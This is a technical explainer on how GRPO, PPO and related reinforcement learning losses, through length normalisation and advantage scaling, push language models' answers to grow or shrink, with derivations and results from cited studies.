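net push = N · σ · (L₁ − L₀)

The sign depends only on whether correct answers are longer or shorter than incorrect ones. Two groups of eight, from the same model under the same verifier, can push in opposite directions:

| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4, averaging 600 tokens | 2, averaging 1,200 tokens |
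| Incorrect answers | 4, averaging 900 tokens | 6, averaging 900 tokens |
| σ | 0.5 | 0.433 |
| Net push | 8 × 0.5 × (−300) = −1,200 | 8 × 0.433 × 300 ≈ +1,039 |

In a batch containing both problems, the pushes would almost cancel. The formula also settles the earlier example of four answers, where the correct one had 200 tokens and the three wrong ones averaged 617. Its net push is 4 × 0.433 × (200 − 617), or about −722. (One of the wrong answers hit the cap and has no end token, which changes the total by about one.)

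The factor σ is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are correct. It is still 0.33 when only one in eight is correct, and it is zero when all eight are correct or all eight are wrong. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) notes that training on hard problems can lengthen answers to easy ones too, and that a right-or-wrong reward cannot correct this on problems the model always solves. In that paper's runs, the growth in length came with more repeated word pairs and self-questioning phrases.

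For simplicity, the derivation omits the division by response length in GRPO's original loss and counts every token's push equally, although a push affects length much only where the answer might have stopped. A net push of −1,200 therefore does not mean that answers will become 1,200 tokens shorter, and even the sign could be wrong for some arrangements of stopping places.

### An exact version for an idealised policy

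The token count can be avoided by imagining a policy that is simply a list of possible answers, each with a probability that training can adjust freely. The natural gradient is the direction that raises expected reward fastest for a given amount of change in these probabilities, as opposed to change in a network's parameters. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives the resulting motion for a general training signal. When the signal is the reward r, the probability pᵢ of answer i changes at the rate

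dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the mean reward. Multiplying both sides by the answer's length ℓᵢ and summing over all answers gives the rate at which expected length changes:

d(expected length)/dt = Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)ℓᵢ = Cov(reward, length)

The covariance is positive when longer answers tend to earn more and negative when they tend to earn less. For a reward of 1 or 0, it equals μ(1 − μ)(L₁ − L₀). Dividing the reward by σ, as GRPO does, changes the covariance to σ(L₁ − L₀). This equals the net push per answer that Han and colleagues obtained by counting tokens, so their rough count is correct for this idealised policy.

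The idealised policy also limits how far length can move. Every correct answer's probability grows by the same proportion, so the ratio of long to short correct answers stays the same, and expected length ends at the original mean for correct answers. It would go from 750 tokens to 600 in the first group above, and from 975 to 1,200 in the second. A run in which answers grow from hundreds of tokens to many thousands must involve more than a change in the mix of answers the model could already write. The network has to generalise and produce longer answers than before, and the next change in length then depends on the covariance between length and reward among those new answers.

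Real networks use the same parameters for every token and every prompt, so an update that raises one answer's probability also changes others. Schwab shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards with each answer weighted by the inverse of its length, a small natural-gradient step never lowers the success rate if the probabilities can be adjusted freely. The same kind of step does lower it in a policy with three possible outcomes and only one adjustable parameter. In *IAPO*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give tokens extra advantage for reducing uncertainty about the final answer. They prove that, for a small step, the expected length differs from plain GRPO's in proportion to the covariance between length and the extra term's summed gradient signal over the answer. That signal depends on the network's own gradients, so it cannot be calculated from rewards and lengths alone.

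### Same problem or different problems

L₁ and L₀ in the formula describe answers to one problem. Many published comparisons pool answers to different problems, and these nearly always find that incorrect answers are longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 3,518 tokens when correct and 11,519 when incorrect on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Phi-4, a model without long reasoning, averaged 529 tokens when correct and 1,107 when incorrect.

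Models give longer answers and make more errors on hard problems, so the length gap between correct and incorrect answers, pooled across problems, can have the opposite sign from the length change that training produces. For example, an easy problem might have six correct answers averaging 500 tokens and two incorrect ones averaging 400, while a hard problem has two correct answers averaging 1,500 and six incorrect ones averaging 1,400. Correct answers are 100 tokens longer on each problem, and each group has a net push of +346. When the two groups are pooled, however, correct answers average 750 tokens and incorrect ones 1,150. Someone looking only at the pooled averages would expect training to shorten answers, but it would lengthen them.

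Even the pooled relation between length and accuracy varies by model and task. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH-500 into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% in the third and fourth tenths and fell to 44% in the longest tenth, but accuracy was essentially flat across lengths for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3. For models that also take images, *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found that incorrect answers were longer than correct ones on reasoning tasks. It found no clear relation on perception tasks, where mistakes usually come from misperceiving the image.

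*ShorterBetter* (2025) has the most direct same-problem measurement. It sampled ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems, discarded problems where all ten were correct or all were wrong, and compared the mean lengths of correct and incorrect answers to each remaining problem. Incorrect answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Under the formula, gaps this large would push hard toward shorter answers.

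Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 answers per question from ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. To remove differences between questions, they subtracted each question's average length and average correctness score from its answers' values before correlating the two. For most models, shorter answers were more often correct on both sets. This held most consistently on the harder mathematics problems. Results were mixed on the easier ones, and some of the DeepSeek models were more often correct when their answers were longer.

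*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) made the same kind of within-question comparison on four tasks and found almost no length gap between correct and incorrect answers from general-purpose models, except Llama-3.1-8B. The large negative gaps come mostly from models that have already learned to reason at length. Reinforcement learning often starts from a model that has not, so those gaps are a poor guide to the first steps of such a run.

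A difference between two means also hides how accuracy varies with length. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, ranked ten answers to each question from shortest to longest and computed accuracy at each rank. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy peaked at the second-shortest answer on the MATH benchmark and at the fourth-shortest on GSM8K, then declined. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a similar peak only on problems that the model solves some of the time, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy problems and low at almost any length on the hardest.

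When accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls, the effect of training on length depends on how long the policy's answers currently are. If most are shorter than the best length, the correct ones will tend to be the longer ones, and training will lengthen answers. If most are longer than the best length, training will shorten them. The direction can therefore change during a run, even on a single problem.

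The token cap exaggerates the disadvantage of long answers, because truncated answers usually count as wrong. Su and colleagues used a cap of 8,000 tokens, and the incorrect answers on MATH averaged over 6,000, so many were probably cut off. But the cap cannot explain all of the disadvantage. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found in pooled data from six benchmarks that longer answers were more often wrong even when they finished well below a cap of 32,000 tokens.

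### Does length cause errors, or does difficulty cause both?

A training step changes answer length according to the covariance between length and reward, whatever caused that covariance. Making correct answers more likely raises accuracy even if their length did not affect whether they were correct. The cause matters when a developer wants to know whether even longer answers would be better or whether shortening them would do harm.

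Models write longer answers to harder problems, up to a point. Su and colleagues compared problems that two small models, DeepScaler and a distilled model, both solved in all ten attempts with problems that only one of them solved every time. On MATH, DeepScaler averaged 1,691 tokens on the problems both models always solved and 2,833 on those only it always solved. All of these answers were correct, so errors cannot explain the difference. But both models wrote less on the hardest MATH problems, which neither ever solved, than on those that only the distilled model never solved.

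This explains much of the pooled gap but not the gap within a problem, where the difficulty is the same for every answer. In one attempt the model may find a good approach immediately, while in another it takes a wrong turn, tries to recover and produces an answer that is both long and wrong. Fatemi and colleagues describe "deadends", points from which the model is unlikely to reach the correct answer, which often appear as endless repetition or a long detour. On this account, a bad start causes both the length and the error.

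Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared longer and shorter answers that took the same approach. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, paired shorter answers with ones at least 1.5 times as long, and kept only the pairs that a language model judged to follow the same plan. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but the relation shrank to about zero among pairs with the same plan. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answer was 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500, with a confidence interval that just reached zero.

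Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were an exception. With the plan held fixed, their longer answers were about two points *more* accurate, or three points when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the pairs. In *ShorterBetter*, incorrect answers from the same family of models were over 5,000 tokens longer than correct ones. The problem sets differ, but together the results suggest that a verifier can push such a model strongly toward shorter answers even though some of the extra tokens help. Wang and Reid found that the additional text in winning answers contained more checking, such as substituting a result back into the problem. Restating or elaborating made no difference.

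Holding the plan fixed excludes answers that became long because the model abandoned one plan for another, and switching plans is one of the main things long reasoning is supposed to make possible. The experiment shows that wordiness has little effect, but not whether a second attempt within the same answer helps enough to justify the extra tokens.

Feng and colleagues studied those abandoned attempts in incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They located a branch of reasoning that the model had given up, then had the model continue from that point eight times, with the branch left in, replaced by a short summary, or removed. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

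| Model and branch | Left in | Summarised | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the abandoned branch raised success by 8 to 14 points, so extra length can contribute to failure as well as result from difficulty. Text from a failed attempt makes the rest of the answer worse, even after the model has moved to another approach. The effect may differ in size for answers in general, because the researchers edited only answers that had ended wrong, and correct answers contain abandoned branches too. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes a second way that extra reasoning does damage, in which models often reach the correct answer, keep reasoning and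 then switch to a wrong one.

Neither result implies that the number of tokens is itself harmful. In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid padded concise solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. The best reading of these tests is that failed branches lower accuracy, useful checks raise it, and length reflects how much of each an answer contains. A right-or-wrong reward reinforces whichever mixture succeeded in the current samples, and length changes as a result.

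This account does not easily explain some growth in length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through GRPO training and found that its incorrect answers became longer while its correct ones stayed about the same length. If incorrect answers were also longer than correct answers to the same problem, the reward should have been shortening answers. Part of the growth may come from selection, since the problems a model still gets wrong late in training are the harder ones. The paper attributes the growth to the way GRPO spreads one advantage over all the tokens of an answer and divides by the answer's length.

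## How the loss formula pushes length by itself

The formula for the net push, N · σ · (L₁ − L₀), leaves out the division by answer length in GRPO's original loss. With that division, GRPO maximises

J = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/ℓᵢ) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ]

The first sum runs over the N answers in the group and the second over the tokens of each answer. Answer i has length ℓᵢ and advantage Aᵢ, and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for its token at position t. Before the policy has moved, every ρ is 1, so each token of answer i has weight Aᵢ/(Nℓᵢ). Under this scheme, called per-response averaging, two answers with the same advantage have the same total weight, but that weight is spread over more tokens in the longer one.

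Liu and colleagues pointed out in March 2025 that dividing by response length favors short answers when they are correct and long answers when they are wrong. If two correct answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of +1, each token of the short one, including its end token, is reinforced ten times as strongly, so the policy learns the short answer faster. If both answers are wrong and have an advantage of −1, each token of the short one is penalized ten times as strongly, so the policy moves away from the long answer more slowly.

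Stopping depends on the end token at one position, and the push on that token shrinks as the answer gets longer. Fatemi and colleagues object to considering only the divisor, because a longer answer also has more terms in its sum, so its total contribution does not shrink. This is true of the whole answer but does not change the push on the end token. They reach much the same conclusion with a different argument. They prove that lowering the end token's probability reduces the loss when the advantage is negative, and that raising it does so when the advantage is positive. They also show that, of two correct answers with equal advantages, the shorter usually has the larger gradient at its first token.

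### A group with equal average lengths

Suppose a group contains two correct answers of 900 tokens each and two incorrect ones of 100 and 1,700 tokens. Half the answers are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. Both kinds average 900 tokens, so with equal token weights there should be no net push. The table gives the push on each token under both rules, in units of 1/3,600 because the group has 3,600 tokens.

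| Answer | Length | Equal token weights | Per-response averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct | 900 | +1 | +1 |
| Incorrect | 100 | −1 | −9 |
| Incorrect | 1,700 | −1 | −0.53 |

With equal weights, the pushes add up to 900 + 900 − 100 − 1,700 = 0, and those on the four end tokens also add up to zero. With per-response averaging, each answer's total is 900 in size, so the overall sum is still zero, but the pushes on the end tokens add up to 1 + 1 − 9 − 0.53 ≈ −7.5 and those on the ordinary tokens to +7.5. This makes stopping less likely and continuing more likely, so the update favours longer answers. If the verifier had accepted the 100-token and 1,700-token answers and rejected the other two, every sign would flip and the update would favour shorter answers by the same amount.

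The idealised policy from the previous section gives a general rule. Dividing by length replaces the signal r − r̄ with (r − r̄)/ℓ. Putting this into the equation for expected length gives

d(expected length)/dt = −(mean length) · Cov(reward, 1/length)

Under per-response averaging, the direction of the push on length depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have the higher average of 1/length, and the shortest answers dominate that average. In the example, the average is 1/900 for the correct answers but about 1/189 for the incorrect ones, because one of them has only 100 tokens. The incorrect answers therefore count as the shorter group under this loss. The 1,700-token answer gains probability despite being wrong, since its signal of −1/1,700 is less negative than the group's average of about −1/478.

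Dividing by response length therefore matters most when lengths vary widely among correct answers or among incorrect ones. Wide variation among incorrect answers adds a push toward longer answers, and among correct answers it adds a push toward shorter ones. When lengths don't vary within either group, per-response averaging and equal weights have nearly the same effect. For example, if four correct answers have 600 tokens each and four incorrect ones have 900 each, per-response averaging shortens answers only about 4% faster than equal weights do when both rules are scaled to the same average weight.

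This qualifies the argument in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that hard training sets produce more incorrect answers, so the division lengthens answers until the model can solve most of the questions. A majority of incorrect answers is not enough, because the advantages still sum to zero. If seven of eight answers are wrong, the correct one has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. The wrong answers must also be short, or include some very short ones, for the division to favour length.

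In other tasks the same formula discourages length. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to find large numbers of objects in an image. A successful answer that lists about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Per-response averaging gives each token of the short answer about ten times the weight. Early in training, short answers are also more likely to have a positive advantage, and together these effects push the policy toward finding fewer objects.

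Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) show that unequal weights also systematically bias the gradient on opening tokens that the answers share. If the four answers above all begin with the same sentence, that sentence cannot explain why two succeeded and two failed. With equal weights, the four answers' pushes on each of its tokens cancel. With per-response averaging, they add up to −7.5 units on each token, so the update discourages the opening because one of the failures was short.

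### The same division in PPO code, and what happened without it

PPO's formula sums over tokens without dividing by length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in the PPO code of five open-source projects: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Some of this code predates GRPO. They suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where programs pack text into sequences of one fixed length, so averaging over tokens means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the divisor changes with every answer. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both reported growing answers with PPO, but because their code includes the division, those reports are not evidence of growth under an algorithm without the bias.

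Liu and colleagues' own algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), replaces the length with a constant C, such as the token cap, and stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation:

J = (1/NC) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ], with Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using questions from the MATH dataset and a right-or-wrong reward. At first, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms. When the reward's improvement slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited further growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

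A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on mathematical text. GRPO again raised reward and length together. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length, so the growth under GRPO may not be entirely due to the model learning to reason at length.

These runs are good evidence that some of the growth under GRPO was unnecessary. They do not isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once. The early growth under Dr. GRPO can be explained without a biased loss, since an unbiased update still lengthens answers when longer ones are more often correct.

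Removing the length bias does not necessarily change what a model learns. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on correct answers with training only on incorrect ones. GRPO's division by response length favours short answers in the first case and long ones in the second, so it could have distorted the comparison. The researchers repeated the experiment with Dr. GRPO's loss and found the same trends in performance.

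### Dividing by the standard deviation

The other division that Dr. GRPO removes, by the standard deviation σ of a group's rewards, affects how much each prompt contributes. Liu and colleagues note that this division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, because their rewards vary least. But the absolute advantages for those questions also have a smaller total before the division. With right-or-wrong rewards, the total for a group of N answers is 2Nσ² without the division and 2Nσ with it.

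| Correct answers out of 8 | σ | Total signal with division | Total signal without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 (or 6) | 0.43 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 (or 7) | 0.33 | 5.3 | 1.75 |

A problem that the model solves half the time contributes most in both columns. This agrees with a proof in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) that the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is at most a multiple of σ. Dividing by σ narrows the differences between problems. With the division, a problem with one correct answer in eight has 66% of the signal of a problem solved half the time, compared with 44% without it.

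These weights also apply to the push on length. Without the division by σ, a group's net push is N · σ² · (L₁ − L₀), so very hard and very easy problems have less influence on the direction of drift. The two problems in the previous section had net pushes of −1,200 and about +1,039, which become −600 and +450 without the division. The harder problem, whose correct answers were longer, loses some of its relative influence. In a training set where long answers help mainly on hard problems, removing the division would slow growth even if the loss had never divided by length. This could account for part of the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

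The value of the constant C probably matters much less. Fontana and colleagues find that AdamW, the standard method for turning gradients into parameter changes, makes training largely insensitive to the scale of the reward. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which mostly cancels a factor common to every answer, like C, but not one that differs between answers or prompts.

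### What PPO's advantages add

Fatemi and colleagues analyse PPO implementations that divide by length. At each token, the algorithm computes the surprise δₜ, which is any reward received there plus the change in the value model's estimate V. The token's advantage adds up the surprises from there on, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A common choice is λ = 0.95. The only reward r arrives at the last token. If V changes little from one token to the next, the only large surprise is the last one, R = r − V. A token k places before the end then has an advantage of about λᵏR, and the whole answer's advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, however long it is. Dividing by the length T gives an average loss of

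L ≈ −R / [T(1 − λ)]

An incorrect answer with R = −0.5 has a loss of 0.1 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 1,000, while a correct one with R = +0.5 has losses of −0.1 and −0.01 at the same lengths. PPO minimises the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that it favours long answers when the model is wrong and short ones when it is right. With λ = 1, every token has an advantage of about R and the average loss no longer depends on the length T, but errors in the value model can then accumulate in proportion to length.

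The optimiser only changes the probabilities of tokens in answers the policy has already written, so a smaller loss on long answers does not by itself make the policy produce more of them. The effect on length comes from how strongly the loss pushes each token's probability up or down. With λ = 0.95, a token 60 places before the end has less than 5% of the end token's advantage, so the push is concentrated on the closing lines. The push on the end token itself is R/T, so short wrong answers lose much more of their probability of stopping than long wrong ones do. This is the same asymmetry as in GRPO, but concentrated near the end of the answer.

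To test the theory, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. The loss fell as answers got longer, which they regard as direct evidence that minimising the loss drove the growth. But a loss that contains 1/T falls whenever answers get longer, whatever the cause, so the correlation cannot show which caused which. The growth itself is more informative, because longer answers never earned a higher reward.

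With GRPO, by contrast, answers to four problems that the same model could not solve shrank to under 80 tokens. All advantages were zero, leaving only the KL penalty. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers receive less of this penalty. Their explanation is uncertain, because GRPO's original loss also averages the penalty over an answer's tokens, so a shorter answer does not automatically reduce the penalty.

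They propose training first on hard problems and then on a few that the model sometimes solves. For the second phase, they trained two distilled models with PPO on eight problems from MATH. The reward was +1 for a correct answer in the required box, −0.5 for an incorrect one and −1 for no boxed answer.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before and after | Mean length before and after |
|---|---|---|
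| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 |
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| 7B, MMLU-STEM | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

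Averaged over the four benchmarks, length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger, and accuracy rose slightly. The rise came entirely from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but accuracy fell by one to three points on every mathematics benchmark. The researchers chose checkpoints for their short answers and reasonable accuracy, so the table shows results from a favourable point in training.

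Training on eight problems was evidently enough to cut length by about half. This does not show that the loss formula caused the drop, because these distilled models write much longer answers when they are wrong than when they are right. Making correct answers more likely would also have shortened the output under an unbiased loss.

### Averaging over all tokens

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reinforcement learning system, keeps GRPO's advantages and divides the group's summed loss by its total number of tokens:

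J = (1/Σᵢℓᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ]

In DAPO itself the upper and lower clipping limits differ, which does not affect the weights. This is token-level averaging, the "equal token weights" column in the group of four. As *HISPO* (2026) notes, answers longer than the average now get more total gradient than before and shorter ones get less. DAPO's developers wanted this because they had found that per-response averaging penalised bad patterns in long answers too weakly, so that length and the randomness of the policy's choices grew in an unhealthy way. With token-level averaging, a pattern that lowers the reward gets the same push per token in a long answer as in a short one. (DAPO also penalises overlong answers in the reward, which is a separate control.)

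*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found the opposite effect on length. Its token-level runs consistently produced longer answers than GRPO did, but not necessarily more accurate ones. The paper suggests that the model writes more to accumulate incremental rewards, but DAPO scores each answer once and gives all its tokens the same advantage, so extra tokens earn nothing by themselves. The covariance formulas explain the result better. Token-level averaging compares answers by length instead of 1/length, so it penalises the worst answers more when they are long and repetitive, and reinforces long answers more when they are often correct.

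Token-level averaging also makes an answer's total weight its advantage times its length, A × ℓ. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as a coupling of length and advantage. In a group with four correct answers of 600 tokens and four incorrect ones of 900, the penalties have 1.5 times the total weight of the reinforcements. The paper's remedy is to compute the mean reward over tokens, so that long answers count for more in the baseline. In this group, the baseline drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Before rescaling, correct answers then have an advantage of 0.6 and incorrect ones −0.4, so the penalties and reinforcements have equal total weight (2,400 × 0.6 = 3,600 × 0.4).

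Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call the same imbalance sign-length coupling. They keep GRPO's advantages but average over the tokens of correct and incorrect answers separately, then weight the two averages by the number of answers of each kind. With k correct answers out of N,

J = (k/N) · (average over correct answers' tokens) + ((N − k)/N) · (average over incorrect answers' tokens)

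Each average is over the clipped terms in the DAPO formula. Reinforcements and penalties have equal total weight, as under per-response averaging, but tokens in answers of the same kind count equally. In the group with lengths of 900, 900, 100 and 1,700, both kinds have 1,800 tokens, so this rule gives the same weights as DAPO's.

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, at its peak and at the last step.

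| Model and training set | Per-response | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Most of the peaks are within a point of one another. The clearest difference is at the end of the Qwen3 runs, where balanced averaging finished about three points above token-level averaging. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of each model's samples. Qwen3's incorrect answers were much longer than its correct ones, which worsens the coupling. Qwen2.5's lengths varied more overall, which makes per-response averaging more harmful. But on one of the two training sets, per-response averaging still finished ahead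 of token-level averaging for Qwen2.5.

They also report that the loss drifted far above zero with token-level averaging and stayed near zero with the other two rules. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because the token-level loss at the start of an update is positive whenever incorrect answers are longer, whether training is going well or badly. The loss at that point equals −Σᵢ Aᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢℓᵢ, which is 0.2 for the group with lengths of 600 and 900.

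The imbalance is not a bias in the sense that Liu and colleagues use, because the exact gradient of expected reward also sums over all the tokens of an answer. Dr. GRPO, which follows that gradient, has the same coupling. Heavy penalties may still make an update noisier or destabilise a long run, as the Qwen3 results suggest. Balancing the two sides makes training steadier but departs somewhat from the exact gradient.

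### Weights between the two extremes

Per-response and token-level averaging are two points on a range of possible rules. ΔL normalization, for instance, multiplies an answer's summed gradient by

wᵢ = (1/M) · ℓᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ ℓⱼ^(−α)

where M is a constant and α controls how strongly length reduces the weight. The aim is to reduce noise. A long answer's gradient is a sum of many noisy terms, and if its variance grows in proportion to length, the least noisy combination weights each answer by 1/ℓ, which corresponds to α = 1. With α = 0, the weights are equal.

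The argument that the method is unbiased relies on its weights always adding up to 1/M. This is sufficient if an answer's length is unrelated to its gradient, but both depend on the same tokens. With α = 1, the relative weights within a group are the same as in GRPO, so in the group of four, each token in the 100-token answer again gets nine times the weight of a token in a 900-token answer. With α = 0.75, it gets 5.2 times the weight. The normalisation changes the relative weight of groups with different lengths, while the choice of α trades noise against length bias within each group.

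λ-GRPO makes the preference itself trainable, with a parameter λ (unrelated to PPO's λ) that controls how a token's weight depends on the answer it belongs to. This avoids having to fix one rule for every model and stage of training. It also means that the length bias can change during a run, so a developer needs to track λ alongside response length to interpret any drift.

### When the algorithm clips whole answers

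Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) changes the probability ratio as well. GRPO computes and clips a separate ratio for each token. GSPO computes one for the entire answer. *ReSPO* (2026) writes the exact ratio W and GSPO's version s as

W = π_new(answer)/π_old(answer), s = W^(1/ℓ)

The root prevents the ratio from growing very large. Suppose the new policy makes each token 0.1% more likely. W is then about 1.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 10,000 tokens. GSPO's s is 1.001 in both cases, so the algorithm treats the two answers alike, although the long one's probability has grown by a far larger factor. *ReSPO* explains that the strength of the correction for samples from an older policy therefore depends on length as well as on how much the policy has changed.

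The root also brings back per-response averaging. Differentiating s multiplies every token's gradient by 1/ℓ, so before the policy has moved, GSPO's update is the same as GRPO's with division by length. Once the policy moves, clipping an answer removes all its tokens from the update. This can strengthen the bias, and answers have become shorter in training with GSPO.

Length-unbiased sequence policy optimization (LUSPO) repairs the formula by multiplying each answer's term by its length:

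J = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ · min[sᵢAᵢ, clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ]

Multiplying by ℓ cancels the 1/ℓ from the root, so the push on each token is again proportional to its answer's advantage. But the multiplication doesn't change s, so the long and short answers in the example still reach the clipping limit together.

### Why no weighting has every desirable property

An unbiased update follows, on average, the gradient of expected reward. Multiplying every answer's gradient by the same constant preserves that direction. A weight that depends on length generally does not. For the weight 1/ℓ and a fixed baseline b, Schwab gives the average update as

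∇E[R/ℓ] − b · ∇E[1/ℓ]

where E is the average over the policy's answers. The first term favours correct answers, especially short ones. The second lowers the average of 1/length, which favours longer answers, and it grows with the baseline. Without length weighting, the baseline affects only the noise. Here it helps determine the direction.

One might also want the update to be length-neutral, meaning that an answer's total weight does not depend on its length in tokens. This requires weighting each token by 1/ℓ, whereas the first property requires a constant weight per token. An update can therefore have both properties only if all answers are equally long.

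Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use that exception. They propose training on pairs of answers with equal lengths, so that the loss needs no correction. Three months later, in July 2026, the same group published a theorem showing that policy optimisation cannot be both unbiased and length-invariant when the reward depends only on the outcome. Schwab notes that this work makes explicit assumptions about which behaviour the available policies can represent (realizability assumptions). The conflict therefore may not arise for some restricted sets of policies. Even where it does, a biased update can depart from the exact gradient and still raise the expected reward.

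### An update that lowers the success rate

Schwab shows with an example that the departure can be large enough to do harm. The example has one prompt and three possible answers, whose probabilities come from three adjustable scores, called logits, through the softmax formula that language models use for tokens. The first answer fails and the other two succeed, and the overall success rate is 0.9.

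| Answer | Length | Probability | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 100 | 0.1 | −0.00189 | +0.00031 |
| Succeeds | 1 | 0.1 | +0.00901 | +0.00140 |
| Succeeds | 100 | 0.8 | −0.00712 | −0.00171 |

The last two columns give the average effect, to first order, of a step of size one with per-response averaging. Dividing by length leaves the one-token success with a signal of 0.1, against 0.001 for the long success and −0.009 for the failure. The one-token success's signal is so much larger that the update lowers both other logits, and it lowers the long success's logit more because that answer is much more common. The failure's probability rises because its logit falls by less than the probability-weighted average change in the three logits. Without the division by length, the same step would have reduced the failure's probability by about 0.0146.

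With these probabilities, the reversal happens only if the two long answers are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Lengths must also vary among the successful answers or among the failed ones; a difference between the average lengths of successes and failures is not enough. Schwab checked a grid of 1,176 combinations of probabilities and found no reversals when the length ratio was 10 or less. At a ratio of 100, the success rate fell in 156 combinations, or 13%. A natural-gradient step on the same three answers would have raised the success rate.

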